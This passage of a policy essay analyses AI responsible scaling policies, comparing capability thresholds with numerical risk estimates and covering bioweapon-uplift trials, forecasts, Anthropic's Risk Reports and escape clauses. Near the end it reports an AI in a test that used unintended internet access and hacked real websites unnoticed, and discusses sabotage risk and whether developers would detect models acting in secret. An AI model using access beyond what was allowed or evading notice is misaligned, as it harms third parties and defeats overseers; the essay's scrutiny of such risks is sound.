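| Every estimate three times too low | 30% | 15% | 30% | 1 in 74 |

The lowest figure is well within the tolerance, and the highest is 135 times the tolerance. A company that wanted to proceed could reach the answer it needed by choosing inputs that were each defensible but slightly optimistic. A capabilities test at least produces an observed result, because the model either completed the task or did not.

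Errors usually cancel out to some extent. If a threefold error is typical for each input and the errors are unrelated, the typical error in the result is about sevenfold. But experts who think alike tend to be wrong in the same direction. A cautious developer could allow for the full 27-fold error, which would require reducing its estimated chance of theft to about 1 in 1,350 a year. That target is demanding, but it is specific enough for the security team to work toward and for outsiders to check.

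A developer that trains an ASL-3 model under its chosen protections has judged the remaining risk acceptable, whether or not it has estimated it. An estimate for a single thief covers only part of the total risk, because it leaves out other thieves, misuse by customers, and accidents. If five countries each had an independent 10% chance of stealing the model, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%.

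### Campos's informal poll

Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. He reported that the answers were "several times above 1%, up to 5%", assuming that developers could measure capabilities only as well as they could in 2023. This could mean that several people gave figures above 1%, or that the typical figure was several times higher than 1%. Elsewhere in the post, he wrote that several experts he had talked to put the catastrophic risk at 1%.

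These figures are very high. A 1% yearly risk would be 100 times the level at which the NRC becomes concerned about core damage, which may not kill anyone. A 5% yearly risk would add up to about 23% over five years. Anthropic's definition of catastrophe began at thousands of deaths, so the chance of a catastrophe by that definition would be higher still.

The poll is weak evidence that the risk was this large. Campos did not say how many people he asked, how he worded the question or how much the answers varied. He asked people around him, who were probably more worried than most experts, and they were judging a kind of system that nobody had built. Their estimates would also be hard to disprove, because humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving a year with a 5% risk of extinction. The poll does show that informed people could put a number on the risk, and that some of them gave numbers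 no regulator would accept in another industry.

### The remedies he proposed

Campos wanted developers to start from an existing framework, such as ISO's adaptation of its guide to AI, and to fit the useful parts of RSPs into it. He counted ARC Evals' safety margins and its analysis of specific threats among those parts, along with many of Anthropic's protections. For companies that kept their RSPs, he suggested several changes:

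- Rename them "Voluntary Safety Commitments", because he thought the existing name assumed that scaling would continue.
- Open each policy by saying that the company adopted it alone, in the middle of a race, and cannot show that it is enough to control catastrophic risks.
- Point readers to a separate document describing the measures that would be enough, and urge governments to require those.
- Promise to follow the stricter measures if every other large developer does so too, under reliable enforcement and with the government's permission to cooperate.

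He also proposed a test of Anthropic's claim that its standards were appropriate to a model's potential for catastrophe. A body with no conflict of interest would choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts who represented the range of opinion. The panel would estimate the yearly chance that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran would steal an ASL-3 model, and the probable consequences. It would also estimate the chance of catastrophic misuse, and of a catastrophic accident before the tests for ASL-4 gave warning. The panel would publish its methods but might share its theft estimates with only a few people, since the estimates could help thieves.

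The panel is the most useful of these proposals because it addresses the worst weakness of the worked estimate, which is that a company can choose its own inputs. The panel would not make the inputs accurate, but if half its members put the risk at 1 in 100 and the other half at 1 in 100,000, the public would learn how little anyone knew, which the word "unlikely" hides. Anthropic would have had to share details of its security, and Campos offered to help find the forecasters.

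Campos's preferred sequence has since entered the guidance that developers use. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, begins with risk identification, risk analysis and risk acceptance. METR drew the template mainly from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and cautioned that it did not necessarily reflect METR's own idea of a good framework. But Campos later wrote that the European code was flawed because RSPs had made a confused notion the standard and policy discussions could not correct it afterwards.

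### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger replied within hours that he found the post "very frustrating". He agreed that the current RSPs were insufficient, but did not think this was the source of anyone's disagreement. He cared more about whether adopting RSPs now would make better regulation easier or harder to get later, and complained that Campos had given this only one short paragraph. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he had called good RSPs "basically necessary as a first step", which is a much weaker claim than saying they make AI safe.

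He was right about the main defenders. Christiano had written the day before that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. In its edits of 26 October, ARC Evals wrote that it had designed RSPs as a first step for safety-minded companies "rather than designed for policymakers", which is close to the disclaimer Campos had asked for. But the companies' language was less modest. Anthropic promised in its introduction that its standards would be appropriate to a model's potential for catastrophic risk, and ARC Evals had published a graph with an area marked as a safe region. Neither had estimated the risk that would remain.

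Campos and Hubinger disagreed about whether governments would have time to strengthen a weak law. Campos would have welcomed a law based on an extremely ambitious RSP, but he expected companies to lobby for a weak one and did not think governments would have time to strengthen it before the danger grew. Supporters often said that a first version would improve, and he asked for an example of any industry that had substantially raised its standards within five years. Aviation had done so over decades, after many crashes. Hubinger expected lawmakers to get many more chances to revise the rules.

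Campos also made an argument about policy that Hubinger did not answer. Ambitious and weak RSPs differ in technical details, and neither kind states how much risk remains, so lawmakers would struggle to tell them apart. Campos expected them to choose a weak one because it would seem to offer safety without slowing development. If he was right, the missing risk estimates affect the question Hubinger considered decisive, because a government that does not know how much risk a first law leaves has less reason to pass a second.

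## The case that scaling policies weaken the push for a pause

Campos feared that lawmakers would adopt a weak scaling policy because it seemed to offer safety without slowing development. Pause advocates thought RSPs were already making a pause look unnecessary. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called voluntary commitments from AI companies an "inappropriate and insufficient" response to the risk of extinction. They wanted an international consortium to oversee advanced AI and a global cap on the computing power used to train it. Governments have less reason to create either if they believe companies already have the danger under control. Much of the dispute was therefore about what defenders of RSPs were telling the public.

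### The honesty dispute

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabe published the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Leahy headed the AI company Conjecture and had consistently opposed building larger models. The two had discussed a pause with safety researchers, investors and politicians. People repeatedly told them that stopping would be great but was infeasible, and that they themselves would advocate something feasible instead. These people thought asking for too much would cost them credibility, so they planned to say little about what they really wanted while avoiding outright lies.

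Leahy and Gabe considered this lying, which they defined as hiding one's beliefs in a way that predictably misleads others, whatever the intent. Their newest example was RSPs. They wrote that many safety researchers endorsed these policies much more loudly than they voiced their private belief that a saner world would immediately stop all progress toward artificial general intelligence. As a result, people kept telling Leahy and Gabe that they were in a minority and that the safety community knew an acceptable way to continue, and AI companies used the same argument against them.

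Leahy and Gabe accused Christiano of the "loudest silence" and said he could easily prove them wrong by stating his view in public. Their essay was online by 24 October, the day he published his preference for a global, enforced pause. Three days later, Karnofsky wrote that he would pause the world now if it were up to him. These statements support part of the accusation, since two of the main advocates of RSPs did prefer a pause, but they also met the standard of openness that Leahy and Gabe had set.

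The most popular reply under the essay was that most people would not call this behaviour lying, although it might be misleading. The commenter compared it to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigning for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That is honest as long as the campaigner does not hide the preference for $20. But Leahy and Gabe's complaint was that researchers hid their real preferences, so the comparison defends only those who had spoken openly.

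Another commenter asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the companies' safety teams believed that progress should stop. If they did not, the essay would be mistaking honest disagreement for dishonesty. Leahy and Gabe relied on private conversations and gave no names or numbers, so outsiders could not tell how common the concealment was. Hubinger at least does not fit their description, because he wrote openly that he did not expect the next generation of models to threaten human survival.

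The accusation is stronger against company executives, because lawmakers deciding how to regulate their companies had a stronger claim to full answers than readers of a forum post did. A third commenter recalled a US Senate hearing in May 2023, where a senator asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman answered by talking about jobs. After another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". The commenter called this a lie of omission, and noted that Amodei had implied on a podcast that the chance of disaster was 10–25% but had not told the Senate so.

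A commenter who worked in animal advocacy objected to the essay's strategy, arguing that other social movements would have made no progress without people willing to compromise and work within the political system. Someone else replied that movements also benefit from a radical flank, an uncompromising group that makes moderate demands look reasonable. If so, pause advocates and RSP advocates could help each other, but RSP advocates would undo much of the benefit if they dismissed pause advocates as unreasonable.

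### Ideal policies and actual ones

Pause advocates thought scaling policies were weakening the push for a pause. Amodei had called stopping AI development an extreme position, and ARC Evals had described RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground". In the *RSPs are pauses done right* thread, a commenter argued that the chance of a moratorium or a licensing system depends partly on what respected organisations say about it, so Anthropic and ARC Evals make such measures less likely when they call them unrealistic.

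The same commenter accused RSP advocates of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim, retreating to a safer one when challenged, and later returning to the bold one. In this case the bold claim was that governments could rely on RSPs like those that existed, and the safer one was that a very good RSP would reduce risk.

The commenter thought a good RSP would list specific tests for specific dangerous abilities, the scores at which scaling would stop and restart, and the safeguards the company would use, with reasons to expect them to work. It would also explain how to deal with rivals who refused to take part. In the commenter's view, Anthropic's policy mostly relied on readers trusting the company to work out the hardest parts later. The commenter did not blame Anthropic for all of these gaps, and objected mainly to how its supporters presented the policy.

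Oliver Habryka saw a similar confusion between Anthropic's RSP, which he said was the only real one, and the ideal version that some people at ARC Evals had in mind. Mowshowitz quotes his comment in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

One reply was that writing a good RSP is a hard open problem and nobody could have written much better commitments. The critic answered that if nobody could write an adequate policy, advocates should tell governments so and say that the world might need to pause for decades. The critic also thought that one or two weeks of work with a few advisers would produce stronger commitments, but conceded that Anthropic might reject them as too costly.

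Hubinger replied that he had been describing how RSPs could succeed and had never claimed they were enough. He was "really happy to see all the people pushing for strong asks" and wanted to help them make their requests more concrete. He also agreed that a moratorium, a global limit on computing power or a licensing system would be great.

This answers the charge that Hubinger opposed stronger measures, but the title of his post, *RSPs are pauses done right*, was still misleading. A commenter thought "done right" suggested that other people's pauses were wrong. Hubinger explained that he meant RSPs were the most effective way to pause that he knew of. The commenter replied that the most effective known method might still not work, and asked why he hadn't put it that way in the title. Years later, another reader concluded in the comments that the post had blurred the line between voluntary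 and binding policies. Hubinger's plan did include regulation, but many people would remember only the title.

Other critics thought RSPs appealed to companies because they demanded so little. In another forum's discussion of *RSPs are pauses done right*, Adam Scholl quoted Amodei's remark that a responsible scaling plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". The remark shows that Amodei was recommending the policy partly because it would rarely interfere with scaling. It does not show bad faith, since every conditional pause is designed to slow companies only under certain conditions. Greg Colbourn compared AI companies that did not know how to respond to calls for a pause with fossil fuel companies that did not know how to limit climate change.

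### ARC Evals changes its wording

On 26 October, a month after publishing its proposal, ARC Evals revised it in response to readers. The changes to the opening were substantial:

| Subject | Original wording | Wording after 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Value of RSPs | "One of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes | Wide adoption of high-quality RSPs would significantly reduce risk compared with "business as usual" |
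| Voluntary promises | No warning that they might fall short | They "will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" |
| Regulation | RSPs would help to develop later rules | RSPs would still do this, but are not a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future" |
| People who want a moratorium | RSPs are a possible "middle ground" between them and people who think it is too early to worry | RSPs are intended to appeal to both groups, if the tests are accurate enough |
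| What adopting an RSP shows | That a developer "will in fact identify" when scaling is too dangerous, and react appropriately | Ideally, how likely the developer is to do so |

METR, as ARC Evals is now called, explains the edit in a footnote. Readers had worried that people would see RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. They also worried that people would see a conditional pause as a good substitute for an immediate global pause, even if the world could reliably achieve one. The new text explicitly rules out the first reading, but it does not say that an immediate global pause would be better. The footnote says that views within the organisation varied, and refers readers to posts by Christiano and by Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals.

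The edit is the clearest concrete result of the autumn's criticism. It also supports the critics' reading of the original, which readers could easily have taken as endorsing voluntary promises as the main answer to catastrophic risk.

Amodei made a similar statement at the British summit a week later, telling governments that RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". The philosopher Toby Ord called this a very helpful clarification, since a voluntary promise that is empty as a substitute for regulation can still be valuable as a prototype. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would have relieved much of the anxiety by being equally clear in the policy itself and in everything it told governments.

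### The argument over the name

ARC Evals did not change the name "responsible scaling policy". Habryka thought the name wrongly implied that the speed of scaling was the main thing that mattered for acting responsibly, that responsible scaling was clearly possible, and that AI companies should keep scaling by default. Joe Collman compared it to "responsible fishing policy" and "responsible diving policy", which take for granted that the fishing or diving will go on.

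Collman suggested "responsible training and deployment policy", which removes the reference to scaling but still calls the policy responsible. Anthony Aguirre preferred "controlled scaling" or "safety-first scaling", which keep the assumption that Collman disliked. Mowshowitz's suggestion, "conditional pause commitments", is the most accurate because it describes what the company promises without judging whether the promise is good enough. OpenAI called its planned policy a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" because, it argued, better algorithms could make models much more capable without a significant increase in scale.

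Christiano partly agreed with the critics, accepting that RSP "may not be the right name", but he cared more about whether developers published a clear plan linking dangerous abilities to protections, with specific tests and responses. The name still matters for the political argument because many officials will hear it without reading the policy.

Habryka also wanted ARC Evals to define an RSP by the abilities a developer *claims* it can handle safely. Without that word, the definition assumes the developer is right. ARC Evals did not change the definition's wording.

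### Scaling as the default

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), published the day before the summit, that "there is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now." He still thought companies should write down the conditions under which they would pause, as a first step towards not advancing at all.

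Companies were planning to scale unless they saw a sign of danger. Soares wanted them to stay where they were unless they saw a sign that they really needed to scale. Mowshowitz suggested such a sign might be a rival becoming much more powerful or safety research requiring a stronger model. The choice of default matters most when the evidence is missing or wrong. If a company's tests fail to detect a dangerous ability, it continues scaling under an RSP, but under Soares's rule it would stay put unless it had a separate reason to scale.

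He gave an F to all six companies he assessed, ranking Anthropic's policies first, OpenAI's a close second and Meta's last. In the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, Cambridge reviewers gave Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75% for the same submissions. The marks do not contradict each other, because the reviewers judged only whether companies had met the government's requests. But an official who saw only the 82% could easily conclude that Anthropic had the problem mostly under control, which is the misunderstanding that pause advocates feared.

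Soares thought asking companies for policies was useful but much less important than government action, such as limiting computing power, monitoring chips and halting the development of better ones. He also wanted independent actuaries to estimate the risk each company was creating, so that the public would not have to take the company's word for it. He asked what governments would do if the leading companies stopped because they could not proceed safely, while smaller groups were close behind, which one company's RSP cannot settle.

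A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* warned that regulation based on RSPs could put the burden of proof on the wrong side, letting companies keep scaling until auditors showed clear signs of danger. Other high-risk industries, the commenter argued, have to show that they are safe. The commenter asked ARC Evals to say publicly that developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety.

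Another participant agreed that the burden should probably fall on companies that want to scale, but worried that they might need to scale to get the evidence. This is a problem when the evidence concerns abilities that no current model has. The worry is a weaker reason to continue scaling now because, as Karnofsky pointed out, researchers still have a great deal to learn from existing models.

The two also disagreed about whether Anthropic had promised a pause at all. The critic thought the company could complete its security measures and carry on, so its promise was no more a conditional pause than OpenAI's pledge to spend computing power on safety research. But a prediction market on Anthropic's security commitments put a 35% chance on the company pausing for at least a month, which the critic took as some evidence that the commitments were more concrete than they had seemed. The defender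 replied that a conditional pause is supposed to be avoidable, because that gives a company a reason to build its protections early.

### Whether a small improvement can do harm

Karnofsky acknowledged that people might treat RSPs as sufficient, and that governments might respond by doing nothing or by writing the existing policies into law and stopping there. But he thought it was wrong to oppose an improvement on the grounds that people might mistake it for enough. Critics who always did so would have to reject almost every partial measure, including many that later led to stronger ones.

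Akash, a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, answered that some improvements do more harm than good because they can entrench wrong assumptions or use up a brief period of political attention on something weak. Akash praised Karnofsky for stating clearly that regulation was necessary, and would have been less critical of ARC Evals and Anthropic if they had been as clear. Another commenter, Aysja, objected to Karnofsky calling RSPs a "robustly good compromise", and compared this to negotiating with someone who wants to kill you over how many limbs they may take.

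Aysja's comparison assumes that continued scaling is almost certain to be fatal, but many of the people Karnofsky hoped to win over disagreed with that. Akash's argument assumes only that political attention is limited, so lawmakers who pass a weak rule are less likely to return for a strong one. Hubinger, by contrast, expected early successes to make later ones easier.

Christiano, who supported RSPs, thought they made effective regulation more likely. He wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about them if he believed they made it harder.

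## Whether capability thresholds can stand in for estimates of risk

Hubinger, Christiano and Karnofsky all expected tests to give a recognisable warning before an AI model could cause a catastrophe. If they were right, a developer would not need to estimate the probability of disaster, because test results would show when to act. Campos thought a test result meant little unless the developer also said how much risk it would accept and estimated how much risk its model added. In 2023 neither side could point to a model that had come near a serious threshold, but Anthropic provided a case in May 2025.

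### A threshold reached by elimination

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it switched on its ASL-3 protections for the first time. By then the ASL-3 threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could do this, but the model had scored so well on tests of relevant knowledge that the company "could no longer confidently rule out" the possibility. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" in a statement quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025).

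This is partly what defenders of RSPs had hoped for. A test result led Anthropic to add protections before anyone was hurt, and the company put the burden of proof on itself. But the result gave little information about how dangerous the model was. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either.

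An example with invented numbers shows why a test can be much more informative when it clears a model than when it flags one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would seriously help an amateur build a weapon. The quick tests flag 99% of models that would help, but they also flag 60% of models that would not, because knowing biology is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. If the tests do not flag the model, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 0.3%. If they do, the chance rises only to about 15%. The tests can therefore clear weak models, but they stop being useful once models are strong enough to be flagged every time.

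Anthropic had already struggled to maintain the numerical part of its thresholds. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer. It lacked techniques to predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was minimal.

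### A trial with 153 novices

Anthropic looked for better evidence and supported what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work. Neither the company nor Karnofsky named the trial, but the closest match is one that Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran in the summer of 2025. The match is uncertain because Karnofsky described the results as forthcoming six days after the date on Active Site's paper. Active Site's trial is relevant either way because its participants could use Claude Opus 4, among other models.

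Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

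The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Other results slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated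 that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. These results are fairly good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about a moderate one.

Computer-based tests gave a very different impression. OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who worked on the trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. If Anthropic had relied on tests like these, it would have concluded that AI helped amateurs a great deal.

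Hong and colleagues suggested that novices often cannot tell when a model is wrong or think of the right follow-up question. Models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image. Better-trained users might therefore have done better, and the researchers warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their study also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

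### Karnofsky's grey zone

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that more than nine months after activating ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He called this the "grey zone", where a developer can no longer make a good case that risk is low but cannot yet make a broadly convincing case that it is high. He thought the zone could be vast and that companies would spend a long time in it.

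Karnofsky concluded that he and METR had been wrong in 2023 to imagine that a model would cross a single line, early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough that governments would respond to a warning. In the grey zone, a company that stopped and called for action would have little evidence to show, and he expected people to think it was raising a false alarm.

This weakens Christiano's estimate that a very good RSP could cut risk tenfold, which assumed about a 90% chance of strong evidence arriving in time. If only half of those timely warnings were clear enough to persuade anyone, the chance of a clear warning in time would be 45%. Even a perfect response to every clear warning would then leave 55% of the risk, less than a twofold reduction.

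The grey zone also affects the people who run the tests. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its systems lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. A similar problem arose in February 2026, when Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

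Karnofsky has an interest here, because he used the grey zone to argue for removing the promise to pause from Anthropic's policy. Critics could draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, since the grey zone is a reason to continue only if the people who want to stop have to prove danger. If the developer has to prove safety, as Campos wanted, then failing to show that risk is low is enough to require action. Anthropic followed that rule for ASL-3, when the protections were practical. Karnofsky objected to applying it at higher levels, where he thought the protections would require a pause that could last years and that rivals would not join.

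### Putting numbers on the same danger

Campos had proposed that a panel of forecasters and specialists estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has since done something close to this for biology. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of Active Site's trial. Most expected far more people to succeed, and expected AI to help far more:

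| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. A risk estimate based on that figure would have overstated the danger, much as the first reactor analysts overestimated how often equipment would fail. But the forecasters could learn from the trial how far off they were.

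The same people estimated the chance that in 2028 humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. If a government had set its tolerance at 0.1%, the median estimate would have been three times the limit, and a quarter of the estimates would have been a twentieth of it or less.

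Parry and colleagues also asked how the estimate would change if the trial were repeated with newer models and showed that AI helped more. The answers link a test result to an amount of harm, which Campos said capability thresholds did not do.

| Share of the AI group completing the three tasks | Median estimate of a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Each extra percentage point of success adds roughly 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk. A government willing to accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points could act when the success rate in a trial reached about 10%. If it were willing to accept only 0.02, it would have to act at about 6%, which a trial of this size could not distinguish from no effect. The calculation gives a reason for setting a capability threshold at a particular level and shows how precise the test would have to be.

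The figures rest on judgement, however, and it is hard to say how much they depend on evidence. When the forecasters learned that AI had not measurably helped novices in a large and careful trial, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty of the 65 who answered the second survey did not change their estimate. The small shift may be reasonable, since an outbreak could start with a laboratory accident that has nothing to do with AI.

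### Who decides what is acceptable

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI largely leaves developers to decide how much risk to accept. Signatories must define levels for each major danger, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain how they use these levels to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The definitions may include estimates of risk but do not have to, and the code sets no maximum probability of harm. A developer can therefore comply by using capability thresholds much like those in an RSP.

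Anthropic has not published a number either. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers whose models could help amateurs make weapons provide a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. It attaches no probability to "significantly". Anthropic also has to explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Unlike a risk tolerance, this comparison lets a company accept more danger whenever it expects its next model to be more useful.

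The same version keeps the thresholds but largely stops specifying the tests. Anthropic wrote that it could not say in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, so the policy asks developers for analysis and arguments instead. This is closer to what Campos wanted than the fixed list of tasks in the 2023 policy.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic now publishes its own case every three to six months in a Risk Report. A threshold test checks whether one model can do one dangerous thing, while a Risk Report covers the abilities of all the company's publicly available models and its riskier internal ones, along with the protections in place. For each danger, Anthropic assesses both how much risk its models add to the risk from other companies' models and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

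The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, gave these overall ratings:

| Danger | Rating |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotaging the organisations that rely on them | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automating research in important fields | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups making new kinds | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

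Anthropic had announced that these reports would "quantify risk", but they rate it in words. These ratings have the same weakness that Campos found in the word "unlikely" in the 2023 policy.

Outsiders can still check the reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that it did not adequately support the rating of "very low". METR had significant objections to the rigour of the argument and to how Anthropic interpreted evidence about the use of its models. A threshold test would not have exposed these problems, because it produces a score and no argument. But neither organisation gave a probability, so nobody can say how much their views of the risk differ.

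The second report, published on 14 August 2026, found a lapse in the protections Anthropic had activated for Opus 4. The filters against weapons-related requests had not been running on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No test of a model's abilities could have found this. The lapse was under way in February, when Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of weapons as very low and listed the filters among its protections. An estimate of risk is limited by what the company knows about its own systems, so the nuclear regulator's warning about risks left out of an analysis applies here too.

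Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of harm from misaligned models from very low to low, attributing the change to its "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity tests. An estimate of risk should change in this way when the evidence behind it turns out to be less reliable. It is not obvious how a capability threshold could reflect the incidents, because they did not change any model's test score.

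The argument for the new rating comes closer to a calculation. Anthropic divides the risk into types of misalignment and, for each type, considers the chance that it occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm the company would fail to prevent. Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the formula in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) but doubted that anyone could measure its terms. Much of the argument depends on the claim that models cannot do much in secret, so Anthropic would notice if something were wrong. Mowshowitz replied that the company had run a test in which its AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not notice until it reviewed its records after trouble at OpenAI.

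He was sceptical of the reports at first but came to think they were valuable all the same, because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it could have kept to itself. The company still chooses what to disclose. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review, but Mowshowitz reported that it had not requested one of the August report.

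### Evidence that could settle the question

Catastrophes are too rare for us to check forecasts of them against outcomes. The chance of ten years without a large outbreak is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 90% if it is 1%. Ten such years would therefore be almost no evidence of which figure was right, and by then the models would be long out of use.

Forecasters can instead predict events that happen more often and lie on the path to a catastrophe. Parry and colleagues have already collected some of these predictions. After seeing the 2025 result, their respondents expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If 30% succeeded in a repeat, even forecasters who knew the earlier result would have underestimated AI progress, and their outbreak estimates would deserve much less trust. Companies could also ask forecasters how many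 people will get past a model's filters in the next six months, or whether an audit will find another gap like the one in the contractor chats.

A second check would be to ask two teams to estimate the same risk from the same model, with the same confidential information and without seeing each other's answers. When Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the trial's results and one another's predictions, the range of answers narrowed considerably, but it is hard to tell how much of that came from the evidence and how much from people moving towards the group. Agreement between the teams would not prove them right, since experts can share a mistake. But if their estimates differed by a factor of 200, a company could hardly claim that its own estimate showed the risk was acceptable.

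Both checks take time, which is a problem for thresholds and estimates alike. Anthropic complained that by the time a laboratory trial ends, more powerful models are available. Participants in Active Site's trial finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which no participant had used.

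## Whether a company would stop when its policy said so

Thresholds and risk estimates protect people only if the company stops when the results are bad. In 2023 people could only guess whether a company would. Since then Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and withdrawn its promise to pause, though it later delayed a training run.

### Escape clauses

In its September 2023 proposal, ARC Evals recognised that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, which could make the world more dangerous. For this case it suggested an escape clause, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A developer could keep scaling if it thought other developers' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other way to prevent that risk, including campaigning intensively for regulation. It would still have to work with governments on immediate limits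 for every developer, itself included.

The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using the clause and that its scaling was "no longer safe". Few companies would want to say that about their main product, so they would have a strong reason not to use the clause lightly.

Anthropic's first policy had a narrower clause, which would not cover competition from an ordinary commercial rival. According to GovAI, the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help with the defence.

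In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause in a footnote to version 2.0 of its policy. The company could now lower its protections if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did lower them, it promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

The new condition would be easy to meet. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is close to a threshold, at least one rival probably is too, and the clause applies unless that rival's protections are as good. So from October 2024, Anthropic's promise to pause was firm only if its rivals were equally careful.

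In 2023, Campos objected to escape clauses, arguing that every company thinks of itself as the white knight that has to stay ahead of reckless competitors. Two companies that both believe this can each sincerely cite the other as a reason to continue. The objection is weaker against ARC Evals' wording, because a company that has to call its own scaling unsafe cannot easily keep seeing itself that way. It is strong against Anthropic's 2024 clause, which required the company only to judge that a rival was close and less well protected.

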